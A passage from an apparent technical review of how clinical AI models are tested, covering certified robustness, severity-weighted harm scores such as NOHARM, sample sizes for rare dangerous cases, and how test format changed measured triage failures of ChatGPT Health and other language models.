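Certified robustness aims to prove mathematically that no change up to a certain size alters the model's answer, including changes that are not in the test battery.

The most common method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The tester adds random noise to an image many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, the proof guarantees that it stays the same for every change smaller than

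R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies and not to a single run of the original model. Since the tester only estimates p, it also holds with high probability instead of certainty. It is expensive too: *RRISE* (2026) reports that the original work used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, which comes to over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 images.

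The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which is a poor measure of clinical importance. In a grey X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, darkening every pixel by 0.1 doesn't change the diagnosis, but the distance is 0.1 × 224 = 22.4, almost 40 times the certified limit. Erasing a faint line of 100 pixels, each 0.05 brighter than its surroundings, gives a distance of 0.5, which is within the limit. If that line is the edge of a collapsed lung and the only sign of disease, the certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer with and without it.

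Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that rotations and shifts usually fall outside the certified distance, and that a certificate can cover a wrong answer. A classifier that gives every input the same answer would get a certificate for every input. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. It adds the noise to the image, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reworded question. Certificates are strong evidence that tiny malicious changes to pixels won't change a model's answer, but they provide little evidence about how it will handle images from a different scanner or of a patient who moved.

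### Weights for severity

A severity-weighted score, like net benefit, counts some errors more than others:

weighted harm = (weight of a lost alert × alerts lost) + (weight of a false alert × new false alerts).

With weights of 16 and 1, rounding temperatures scores 670 and the missing lab value 246, which reverses their order by flip rate.

The result depends on the weights. Suppose a perturbation makes alarm A lose 10 alerts and add 20 false ones, while alarm B loses 4 and adds 150.

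| Weight of a lost alert | Alarm A | Alarm B | Less harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 154 | A |
| 16 | 180 | 214 | A |
| 50 | 520 | 350 | B |

The two alarms tie when a lost alert is given about 22 times the weight of a false one. A hospital that thinks a lost alert is worse than 22 false ones should choose B, but testing cannot determine how much worse a lost alert is. The unweighted score also involves a judgement, since it gives both errors a weight of 1. Publishing the tie point would help, because readers who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below 22.

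Weights can also apply to patients. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) ranks patient groups by how much two models disagree about them and how serious the patients' outcomes are. In critical-care data from more than 250,000 admissions, patients with cardiac diagnoses ranked high. A smaller group, defined by both age and a cardiac diagnosis, had a high estimate, but it was too uncertain for the group to count as high priority.

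### Severity of harm in NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed severity-based evaluation of medical language models. Its benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, doctors checked a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated whether each action's benefit outweighed its harm, and how much harm would follow from taking a bad action or omitting a good one. This gave 12,747 ratings of 4,249 actions. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

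The first version tested 31 models, ten times with each of two prompts. The best made about 12 severe errors over the 100 cases and the worst about 40. The share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from about 9% to 22%. A reference model that always recommended reassurance and nothing else made 29 severe errors, fewer than the worst models, but it made them in about 29% of cases, more than any real model. Its safety ranking therefore depends on whether the tester counts errors or affected cases.

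NOHARM's Safety score combines the errors within each case:

case safety = 1 − (weighted sum of errors ÷ weight of a severe error), with a minimum of 0.

A mild error counts as 1 point, a moderate error as 5 and a severe error as 25. The score for a case is 1 minus its total points divided by 25, with a minimum of zero. Two moderate errors and three mild ones therefore give 1 − 13/25 = 48%. One severe error or five moderate ones reduce the score to zero, and a second severe error does not lower it further.

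The ranking changes with the measure:

| Measure | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety (avoiding harm, weighted by severity) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.5% | o1 mini, 46.1% |
| Completeness (cases with every important action recommended) | LiSA 1.0, 67.1% | o3 mini, 28.2% |
| Restraint (avoiding actions of uncertain value) | o3 mini, 69.3% | Llama 4 Scout, 44.6% |

The ranking by harm also only partly matches rankings by accuracy on other tests. Safety correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so that accuracy accounts for less than 40% of the variation in Safety. Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation between Safety and accuracy on MedQA, the medical exam questions. With at most 31 models, a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but a hospital shouldn't use exam scores to choose the safest model.

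Omissions accounted for 77% of severe errors. Part of this comes from the benchmark's design, because omissions would account for 64% even if a model picked actions at random. The excess matters because developers often try to make a model safer by having it recommend less. Making GPT-5 less restrained improved its Safety score, while the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe.

A July 2026 revision added 1,000 altered versions of the cases and tested 20 language models and four clinical tools. Severe errors were possible in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The weights changed to 1, 8 and 24, so a severe error now counts as much as three moderate ones instead of five. In both versions, the researchers looked for weights that kept the ranking stable. This is a sensible way to avoid a fragile ranking, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as three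 moderate harms, or five.

NOHARM uses expert opinion to measure potential harm. Its cases are mostly puzzling outpatient cases rather than emergencies. Language models generated the original list of actions, so the scoring could miss an important step that none of their answers included.

*IatroBench* (2026) reports harm from omissions separately from harm from bad advice, which avoids having to weight one against the other. Claude Opus had average harm scores of 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for bad advice, while GPT-5.2 had 1.13 and 0.09. GPT-5.2 would have the lower combined score only if bad advice counted more than about five times as much as omissions. An Opus model marked the answers, which may have favoured Claude Opus.

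### A gate for dangerous cases

A gate replaces weights with the rule that a model fails if it gets any case on a list of dangerous cases wrong, however good its other results are. If the list included the 16 septic patients without fever whom the alarm originally detected, the alarm would fail by missing even one of them. It would fail both when temperatures are rounded and when a lab value is missing.

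With a gate, good results elsewhere can't compensate for a dangerous failure. But a gate covers only the cases on its list, and somebody has to decide that a silent heart attack belongs there and a mild allergic reaction doesn't. Developers who know the cases can train on them. Like a responsiveness test, the list also needs harmless cases that look alarming.

Because one failure decides the result, reference labels have to be almost perfect. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a gate with 50 cases would contain one or two that a model would fail by answering correctly. A language model's result also depends on chance. A model that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time on each of 50 cases has a 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% chance of passing a single run. A developer who could try three times and report the best run would pass 94% of the time, so the rule has to fix the number of runs and count a failure in any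 of them as failing the gate.

A gate can also be too strict to help a hospital choose between models. If NOHARM had required no severe errors, all 31 models in the first version would have failed. That might be the right verdict for a tool that acts without supervision. For a second opinion that a doctor checks, a hospital would want to know which model fails least and how often doctors make the same errors. On a subset of 30 cases, the best model scored 9.7 points higher on Safety than ten physicians working without AI.

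### A table of results

The fullest alternative is a profile, a table of results for each perturbation, subgroup and level of severity. The sepsis alarm table is a small profile, and it shows that rounding temperatures is the problem and that patients without fever are affected most.

A profile needs the right columns. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an imaging model had an accuracy of 89% for men with a high body mass index but a sensitivity of only 10%. Another group had an accuracy of 61% and a sensitivity of 98%. Someone who read only the accuracy column would try to fix the second group first, although the model was missing nearly all the positive cases in the first. (The sensitivity of 10% has a margin of 10 points either way, and the second group consists of images the model had called positive, which guarantees a high sensitivity.)

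The drawback of a profile is its size. Four perturbations, ten subgroups and three levels of severity give 120 results. If the tester flags differences from the norm at the usual 5% level, about six results would be flagged by chance even if there were no real differences. Hospital staff may not know which results matter, and a company can choose which ones to put in its brochure.

### Writing the specification first

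*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, a 2025 comment in *npj Digital Medicine* by Xian, Baker and colleagues, bases its proposal on deciding in advance which rows matter. They examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, given for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence because the differences between the datasets are usually unknown. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from external sites, 5.9% on deliberately shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data.

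Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations that most need testing. Each test should pair a way inputs go wrong with the performance measure that needs protecting. For the sepsis alarm, an entry might require that it lose no more than 2 of its 160 correct alerts when staff round temperatures to the nearest degree. They prefer realistic errors, such as misspelt drug names and common scanner faults, to arbitrary changes within a mathematical distance of the original input, though they accept that the two kinds of test overlap.

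One of their two examples is a chatbot for a pharmacy that sells over-the-counter medicines. Its specification covers conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, dose limits, drug interactions, typing errors and requests for drugs that don't exist. The other example is a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans. Its specification covers machines from the four largest manufacturers and allows the tool to reject poor-quality images.

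The proposal makes testing more relevant and easier to check, but it includes no evidence yet that it makes models safer. Its examples also have no pass marks or severity ranking. The pharmacy list has no entry for a customer who needs an ambulance, such as a man who asks for an antacid while having a heart attack. This may be only because the example is short, but a chatbot could meet every item on the list and still sell him the antacid. A written specification at least lets a pharmacist notice the gap and object before anyone uses the chatbot.

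### The case for keeping a single number

A single number is still useful. A developer who updates a model every month needs to know whether the new version is better, and this is rarely clear from comparing two tables of 120 results, because some results improve while others get worse. Zhang and colleagues combine their scores because a hospital has to deploy one model, and many candidates perform about equally well on ordinary data.

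A number can also trigger an automatic check. With weights of 16 and 1, the sepsis alarm's average weighted harm over the four perturbations is 265. If an update raised this to 400 on the same patients, the developer's software could block the release until somebody examined the table. This check catches many regressions with little effort, but it would miss an update that protected ten more patients with fever but ten fewer without it. The developer should therefore also set a separate threshold for the smaller group.

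Buyers also need to compare products, and few have the staff to study a full profile. But a ranking can suggest differences that the data don't support. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company "ranks #1 again" on the revised NOHARM, ahead of three competitors, but the four clinical tools did not differ significantly in their rates of severe error on that version. A buyer worried mainly about severe errors had little reason to prefer AMBOSS, and could reasonably have chosen on price or on how well each tool fitted the hospital's records system.

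## How many dangerous cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital tests its sepsis alarm on 20 septic patients without fever, and the alarm detects all 20. The alarm could still be unsafe, because one that misses a tenth of such patients would detect all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A clean result is more reassuring when the test has more cases and the cases are independent.

### The rule of three

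If a model fails on a share p of a certain kind of patient, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

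This approximation, the rule of three, gives an upper limit of 15% for 20 cases. The exact limit is 13.9%. The true rate may be much lower, but 20 cases are too few to show it.

| Independent cases, no failures | 95% upper limit (exact) | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate gets this result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
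| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

To show that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous cases, a tester needs to run about 3,000 of them without a failure. The exact figure is 2,995. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives it for software that reads financial documents, but it is the same in any field.

In the invented example, septic patients without fever are 0.2% of admissions. A random sample would need 1.5 million admissions (3,000 ÷ 0.002) to include 3,000 of them, which is 30 years' worth for a hospital that admits 50,000 patients a year.

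The harm-based limit from earlier, a loss of at most 1.25% of detected cases, is more practical. To show that the alarm meets it, a test needs 239 detected cases with no lost alerts, and the alarm's test had 160. To reach 239 at 80% sensitivity and 2% prevalence, the hospital would need about 15,000 patients instead of 10,000.

Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group, but can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. If none of 300 participants has a seizure, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% even if the drug never causes seizures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, because even a large sample can't make up for failures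 they would have missed.

A clean result can still be strong evidence against fairly common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% rate of harmful answers would get through 520 independent prompts without giving one only 0.5% of the time. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time, so the same clean result is almost no evidence against failures that rare.

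### Leaving room for a few failures

A test that allows no failures will reject many good models. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, works through this problem for triage software that reads messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. One aim was to show that the software labels fewer than 1% of critical cases as routine. With no failures, that takes 368 cases. (The rule of three would suggest 300, but Bayizere uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side and replaces the 3 with 3.7.)

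But a model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, well within the limit, has only a 48% chance of getting through 368 cases without a failure. Bayizere therefore calculates that a test needs 720 cases, which would allow two failures and give such a model at least an 80% chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.5%, the test needs 2,470 cases, because a rate closer to the limit takes more data to distinguish from it.

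The same happens with sensitivity. To show that the software detects more than 91% of critical cases, Bayizere needs 365 such cases if the true sensitivity is 95%, and 1,535 if it is 93%. The tester has to guess the true sensitivity before the test, and a slightly optimistic guess can leave the test with far too few critical cases.

### Why sixteen variants are not sixteen patients

All these calculations assume independent cases. If a tester rewrites one description of a heart attack in 16 ways, all 16 responses concern the same illness in the same patient. A model that doesn't recognise that heart attack will probably fail on most of the variants.

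The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of variants per case and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which describes how alike the results within a case are. At ρ = 0, the results for two variants of one case are no more alike than those for two unrelated cases, and at ρ = 1 they are always the same. If a model fails on half of all responses and ρ is 0.5, a failure on one variant means a 75% chance of failure on another variant of the same case.

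The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a triage study whose emergency result came from four cases with 16 variants each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as 64 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 7.5 independent ones.

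| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size of 64 responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 |

For a failure rate near 50%, treating the 64 responses as independent gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 7.5, the margin is about 36 points.

Writing more variants would hardly help, because with ρ = 0.5, four cases can never count as more than 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 independent responses. Adding a fifth case with 16 variants would bring the total to 9.4.

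When some responses fail and others don't, the tester can estimate the correlation ρ from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which do this automatically and treat a group of perfectly correlated questions as a single observation. When nothing fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for a clean result, because the design effect corrects only the variance. Kaur recommends a statistical model of the dependence instead.

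A simpler and more cautious method is to count each original case once and mark it as failed if any variant fails. If four cases have no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 53%.

Bayizere's own test set is an extreme example, with 17,942 messages built from nine sentences. One sentence in the wider collection, about a fever with a rash, has 446 versions that differ only in details such as the greeting, the time and the closing line. If a model got all 17,942 messages right, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.02%. Counting the nine sentences gives 28%. Bayizere's software counts sentences and refuses to give a verdict on this set. (Bayizere worked alone, and no clinician has checked the urgency labels, but neither fact affects this arithmetic.)

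### Ways to obtain more dangerous cases

Testers have several alternatives to waiting for 1.5 million admissions, and the alternatives support different conclusions.

| Source of cases | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enriched sample of real patients | The failure rate in each group, and the overall rate after reweighting | The patients must exist, and the search for them can be biased |
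| Cases written by clinicians | The failure rate on cases of the kind they wrote | Nobody knows how often such patients occur |
| Synthetic patients | The response to a controlled change | The patients or their labels may be unrealistic |
| Automated search | Whether a failure exists | A list of failures gives no rate |

Enriched sampling means deliberately including more dangerous cases than a random sample would. Suppose the hospital selects 500 septic patients without fever and 500 other patients from its old records, and a perturbation flips 10% of the decisions in the first group and 1% in the second. The flip rate in the test is 5.5%, which doesn't describe the hospital's patients. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each group's rate by its real share of admissions:

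0.2% × 10% + 99.8% × 1% ≈ 1.0%.

The 10% for patients without fever needs no correction, and it is usually the figure that matters more.

Enrichment saves testing and labelling, but finding 3,000 dangerous cases still takes the records of about 1.5 million admissions, so hospitals would have to pool their data. How the cases are selected also matters, because a search for recorded diagnoses of sepsis finds only patients whose sepsis a doctor recognised, and those may also be the easiest for the alarm to detect.

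The DiMe Society, a digital medicine organisation, summarises FDA guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. Its summary recommends stress-testing the software on enriched datasets and justifying the sample size, but warns against overrepresenting some subsets.

### Two studies that justified their numbers

IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, set out in advance how many patients with more than mild disease they needed. They wanted to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less, and expected the true figure to be 85%. They accepted a 2.5% chance of passing a system whose sensitivity was only 75%, and wanted at least an 85% chance of passing one at 85%. The standard formula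 gives

n = ((1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.85 − 0.75))² ≈ 149,

which matches the number in their plan. The 1.96 and 1.04 correspond to the 2.5% and the 85%. A similar calculation for specificity required 682 patients without the disease.

To find enough patients with the disease, the researchers enriched the sample partway through by recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar. About 32% of these recruits had the disease, compared with 19% of the others. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease in the final analysis, or 87%. The researchers corrected specificity for the enrichment but not sensitivity, because they wanted more severe cases in the sample. The 87% sensitivity therefore applies to a group with worse blood sugar control than the clinics' usual patients, and severe disease may be easier to detect.

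The trial's size was well justified for more-than-mild disease, but not for the most dangerous forms. Only 38 patients had sight-threatening disease, and the system detected 37 of them. It also detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye, but by the exact version of the rule of three, it could still miss up to 17% of such patients.

A more recent study counted a condition that is itself an emergency. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, tested three commercial products that look for bleeding in the skull on CT scans. They expected a sensitivity of 90% and wanted to measure it to within 2 percentage points:

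n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02² = 864 bleeds.

The researchers needed 864 scans with bleeds and expected bleeds in 30% of scans, so they needed 864 ÷ 0.3 = 2,880 scans in total. They used 3,409, which contained 1,101 bleeds, and the products missed 45 of those bleeds.

That is ample for the three products combined, but each product read a different set of scans, containing 580, 283 and 238 bleeds rather than 864. A hospital would normally buy only one of them, and for a product tested on 238 bleeds with a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is nearly 4 percentage points.

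Many studies choose a sample size large enough only to estimate overall performance. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* calculated a minimum of 59 cases, then included all 221 eligible patients to cover rarer outcomes such as intensive care. Only 20 of those patients went to intensive care, so even with no errors in that group, the upper limit on the error rate would have been 13.9%.

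### Written and synthetic cases

Clinicians can write dangerous cases that a hospital might wait years to see. For *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), physicians wrote 200 cases, of which 132 contained a hazard such as anaphylaxis or a drug interaction. The hazards fall into 18 categories, with about seven cases per category on average. If a model makes no errors on seven cases, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 35%. The set can therefore reveal a general weakness, but it is too small to show that a model is safe on any one type of emergency.

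Test cases adapted from real records are more realistic, but adapting them does not make dangerous ones more common. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) based 40 triage cases on hospital records, but only five were in the most urgent category. The researchers used separate simulations for rare diseases and conditions that a triage tool must not miss.

A failure rate on cases written by clinicians applies only to those cases. Even if a hospital knows how common anaphylaxis is, it can't reweight the result to get a rate for real patients, because they may be harder to assess than a textbook description. The reference labels also limit how low a failure rate the test can establish. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians rated the urgency of 112 cases, and at least 75% of the ratings agreed on one level for only 62. For another 48, the researchers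 accepted either of two neighbouring levels. A test with labels this uncertain can't establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

Software can generate any number of synthetic patients, but the number of real patients they are based on still matters. The 177,507 test cases in the ICU mortality study came almost entirely from five real patients. Testers can use these cases to find the blood pressure at which a model starts to raise an alert for those five, but the cases provide much less evidence about how the model would respond to other patients.

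### What an automated search can establish

An automated search uses the model's results to choose the next input, so it can find failures much faster than random testing. The gradient-based method in the ICU study is one example. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review these methods for systems such as self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance. They distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

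If a search finds a realistic patient for whom the model gives a dangerously wrong answer, the failure exists, however many other cases the model gets right. But, as with the adaptive test on medical exam questions, finding 50 such patients doesn't imply a high failure rate, because they could all be variations on one very rare combination of values.

To estimate a rate, the tester also needs to know how common each input is in reality. Importance sampling tests dangerous inputs more often than they occur and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

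weight = how often the input occurs in reality ÷ how often the test uses it.

Suppose septic patients without fever are 0.2% of admissions but 20% of a test of 1,000 patients, so each has a weight of 0.01. If the alarm misses 40 of them and makes no other errors, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04% of all admissions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that estimating the failure probability also identifies individual failures, including the most likely one. Setting the weights is the hard part for clinical models, because few hospitals know how often a particular combination of six vital signs occurs.

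A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Kaur argues that a campaign of 100 attempts, each based on the previous answer, counts as one trial, so the rule of three does not give an upper limit of 3%. The result's meaning depends on the search's power, which is how often it would find a fault that was there. The tester can measure this with a positive control, a model known to have the fault. For the sepsis alarm, the hospital could plant faults in copies of the alarm, such as making one ignore slow breathing, and run the search from the start on each copy.

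The tester also needs to know how often the search reports a failure in an acceptable model, perhaps because it generates impossible patients. In one of Kaur's examples, a search reports failures in 90% of faulty models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the hospital starts by giving the alarm a 50% chance of being faulty, a search that reports no failures lowers that chance to 10%. If the search instead reports failures in 85% of acceptable models, the same result lowers it only to 40%. Both estimates assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic, since a tester can only plant faults that someone has already thought of.

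## When the design of the test changes the result

Even a test with enough independent cases can give a misleading figure, because the result also depends on how the cases are worded, what kind of answer the model may give, and how that answer is scored. In 2026 these choices led to a dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January to answer health questions from the public. One team found that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Another team gave the same emergencies to six other models and found under-triage rates from 17% to 50%, depending on the format of the test.

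### The ChatGPT Health study

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 clinical domains. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and lab results. The resulting 60 vignettes were short case descriptions written as messages from a patient.

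The researchers ran each vignette under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in total. The conditions varied the patient's race (Black or white) and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care (such as a lack of transport), and whether the vignette included a misleading remark about the symptoms (such as "My friend said it's nothing serious"). Each prompt asked for a short explanation, one of four letters and a confidence rating.

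Three physicians used published guidelines to choose the correct level for each vignette. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
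| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

At level A, every error was over-triage, usually by one level. At level D, 33 of the 64 responses (52%) advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The 35% and 48% are accuracies, so the error rates are 65% and 52%. The figures are easy to misread because the paper's abstract puts them in brackets in a phrase about "the most dangerous failures". For example, a summary for clinicians, epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), calls the system most error-prone in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%).

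The misleading remarks had a clear effect on vignettes with two acceptable levels. The advice changed in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with a remark and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one, so changes were four times as common with a remark. The odds ratio, which compares odds rather than percentages, was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

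According to the abstract, these remarks played down the symptoms and mostly shifted advice towards less urgent care. But some remarks were false alarms, and the odds ratio counts changes in both directions. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, so 19 were towards more. With a remark, 30 of the 32 changed answers were still at an acceptable level. This is strong evidence that a bystander's comment can change borderline advice, but weak evidence that it usually makes the advice less safe.

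Race and sex had no significant effect. Among vignettes that needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%. The data fit a true difference anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points, so they don't rule out a serious bias.

### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The rate depends heavily on which emergencies it includes. The four emergency vignettes cover only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each illness appears with and without test results. The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper gives separate results for each illness and for four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery.

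| Emergencies included | Under-triaged responses | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma only | 28 of 32 | 88% |
| DKA only | 5 of 32 | 16% |
| Asthma and DKA, the published figure | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| Four textbook emergencies only | 0 of 128 | 0% |
| All six | 33 of 192 | 17% |

The researchers added the textbook emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have updated the model in between. They suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. This explanation fits the results, but two illnesses are too few to establish it.

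The design effect also applies to the 16 variants of each vignette. A reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper raised a similar concern in the peer-review file, writing that the test doesn't really stress the model 960 times if the variations hardly affect its answers.

### The same vignettes in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, David Fraile Navarro and three colleagues repeated the test. They used the unaltered version of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man and the text includes no misleading remark or obstacle to care. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered all 60 vignettes in four formats. For the patient-style wording, a language model rewrote each vignette as an ordinary message without adding or removing facts.

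| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 unaltered vignettes, so its overall accuracy was close to that of the six models. The 80.0% is higher than most figures in the first table partly because it includes the vignettes with two acceptable levels. Across all 16 conditions, ChatGPT Health was right in 66% of responses when only one level was correct and in about 96% when two were acceptable.

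The format changed overall accuracy by less than 6 points but tripled the rate of under-triaged emergencies. If a hospital had set a 25% limit on under-triage, the same six models would have passed in two formats and failed in the other two.

### Choosing a letter

In a separate experiment, the replication team wrote their own asthma case and asked five models about it 25 times in each of two formats, one requiring a letter choice and one allowing a free answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in the letter format but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. The number of emergency recommendations rose from 4 to 25 for GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

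This is strong evidence that a forced choice can produce a failure, but it comes from one case that the original study didn't use. On the original asthma vignette without test results, the effect went the other way for GPT-5.2. It chose the emergency department under all 16 conditions when it had to give a letter, but both of its free-text answers to the unaltered vignette scored one level lower. Fraile Navarro's team first claimed in their paper's title that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. After running the full set of vignettes, they changed this to "not only model capability", which fits their results much better.

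*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on three small open models, also found effects in both directions. Answering in free text instead of with a forced letter raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 55% to 72% but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 82% to 72%. Much of the difference for the 4B model came from which letter stood for which advice. When the researchers changed the letter assignments, its accuracy with a forced letter averaged 70%.

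They also looked for the cause inside the models. A simple classifier could identify emergencies from a model's internal activity with an AUROC of 0.95 or more while the model was processing the patient's message. Just before the model chose a letter, the AUROC was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53, close to chance, for Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that the format probably affects how the model produces an answer rather than how it reads the case. But the AUROC was similarly low just before a free-text answer, so the drop alone can't explain why the two formats give different results.

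### Questions that the patient never answers

The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. But a good first reply to a worried patient often depends on something only the patient can find out. When answering in free text, the models typically told the patient with DKA symptoms to check their glucose and ketones, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check.

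The replication team's keyword search suggests that 60% of free-text answers to the patient-style messages said that whether the patient needed more urgent care depended on missing information, and that 37% asked the patient a direct question. In a real conversation the patient would reply and the advice might change, but both studies ended the test after the model's first answer.

The ban itself may have mattered less than the lack of a second turn. When the team added only the ban to a simpler prompt about asthma and DKA, GPT-5.2 still got 5 of 10 right, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 7. The team recommends scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before its advice is scored.

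ChatGPT Health could also express doubt through its confidence rating, but the rating was nearly useless as a warning of errors. According to the peer-review file, its average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the link between confidence and accuracy disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between vignettes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

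### Turning prose into four levels

Free-text answers need to be converted into levels before they can be scored. In the replication, two language models did the conversion. The team told them to score the main recommendation and ignore any advice about what to do if things changed.

The scale makes this harder because it has no level for same-day care. Level C means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and level D means going to the emergency department now. Advice to visit an urgent-care clinic within hours falls between the two, and the judges usually labeled it C. Every under-triaged emergency in the patient-style free-text format was labeled C, so the 50% under-triage rate doesn't mean the models told half the patients to wait until the next day.

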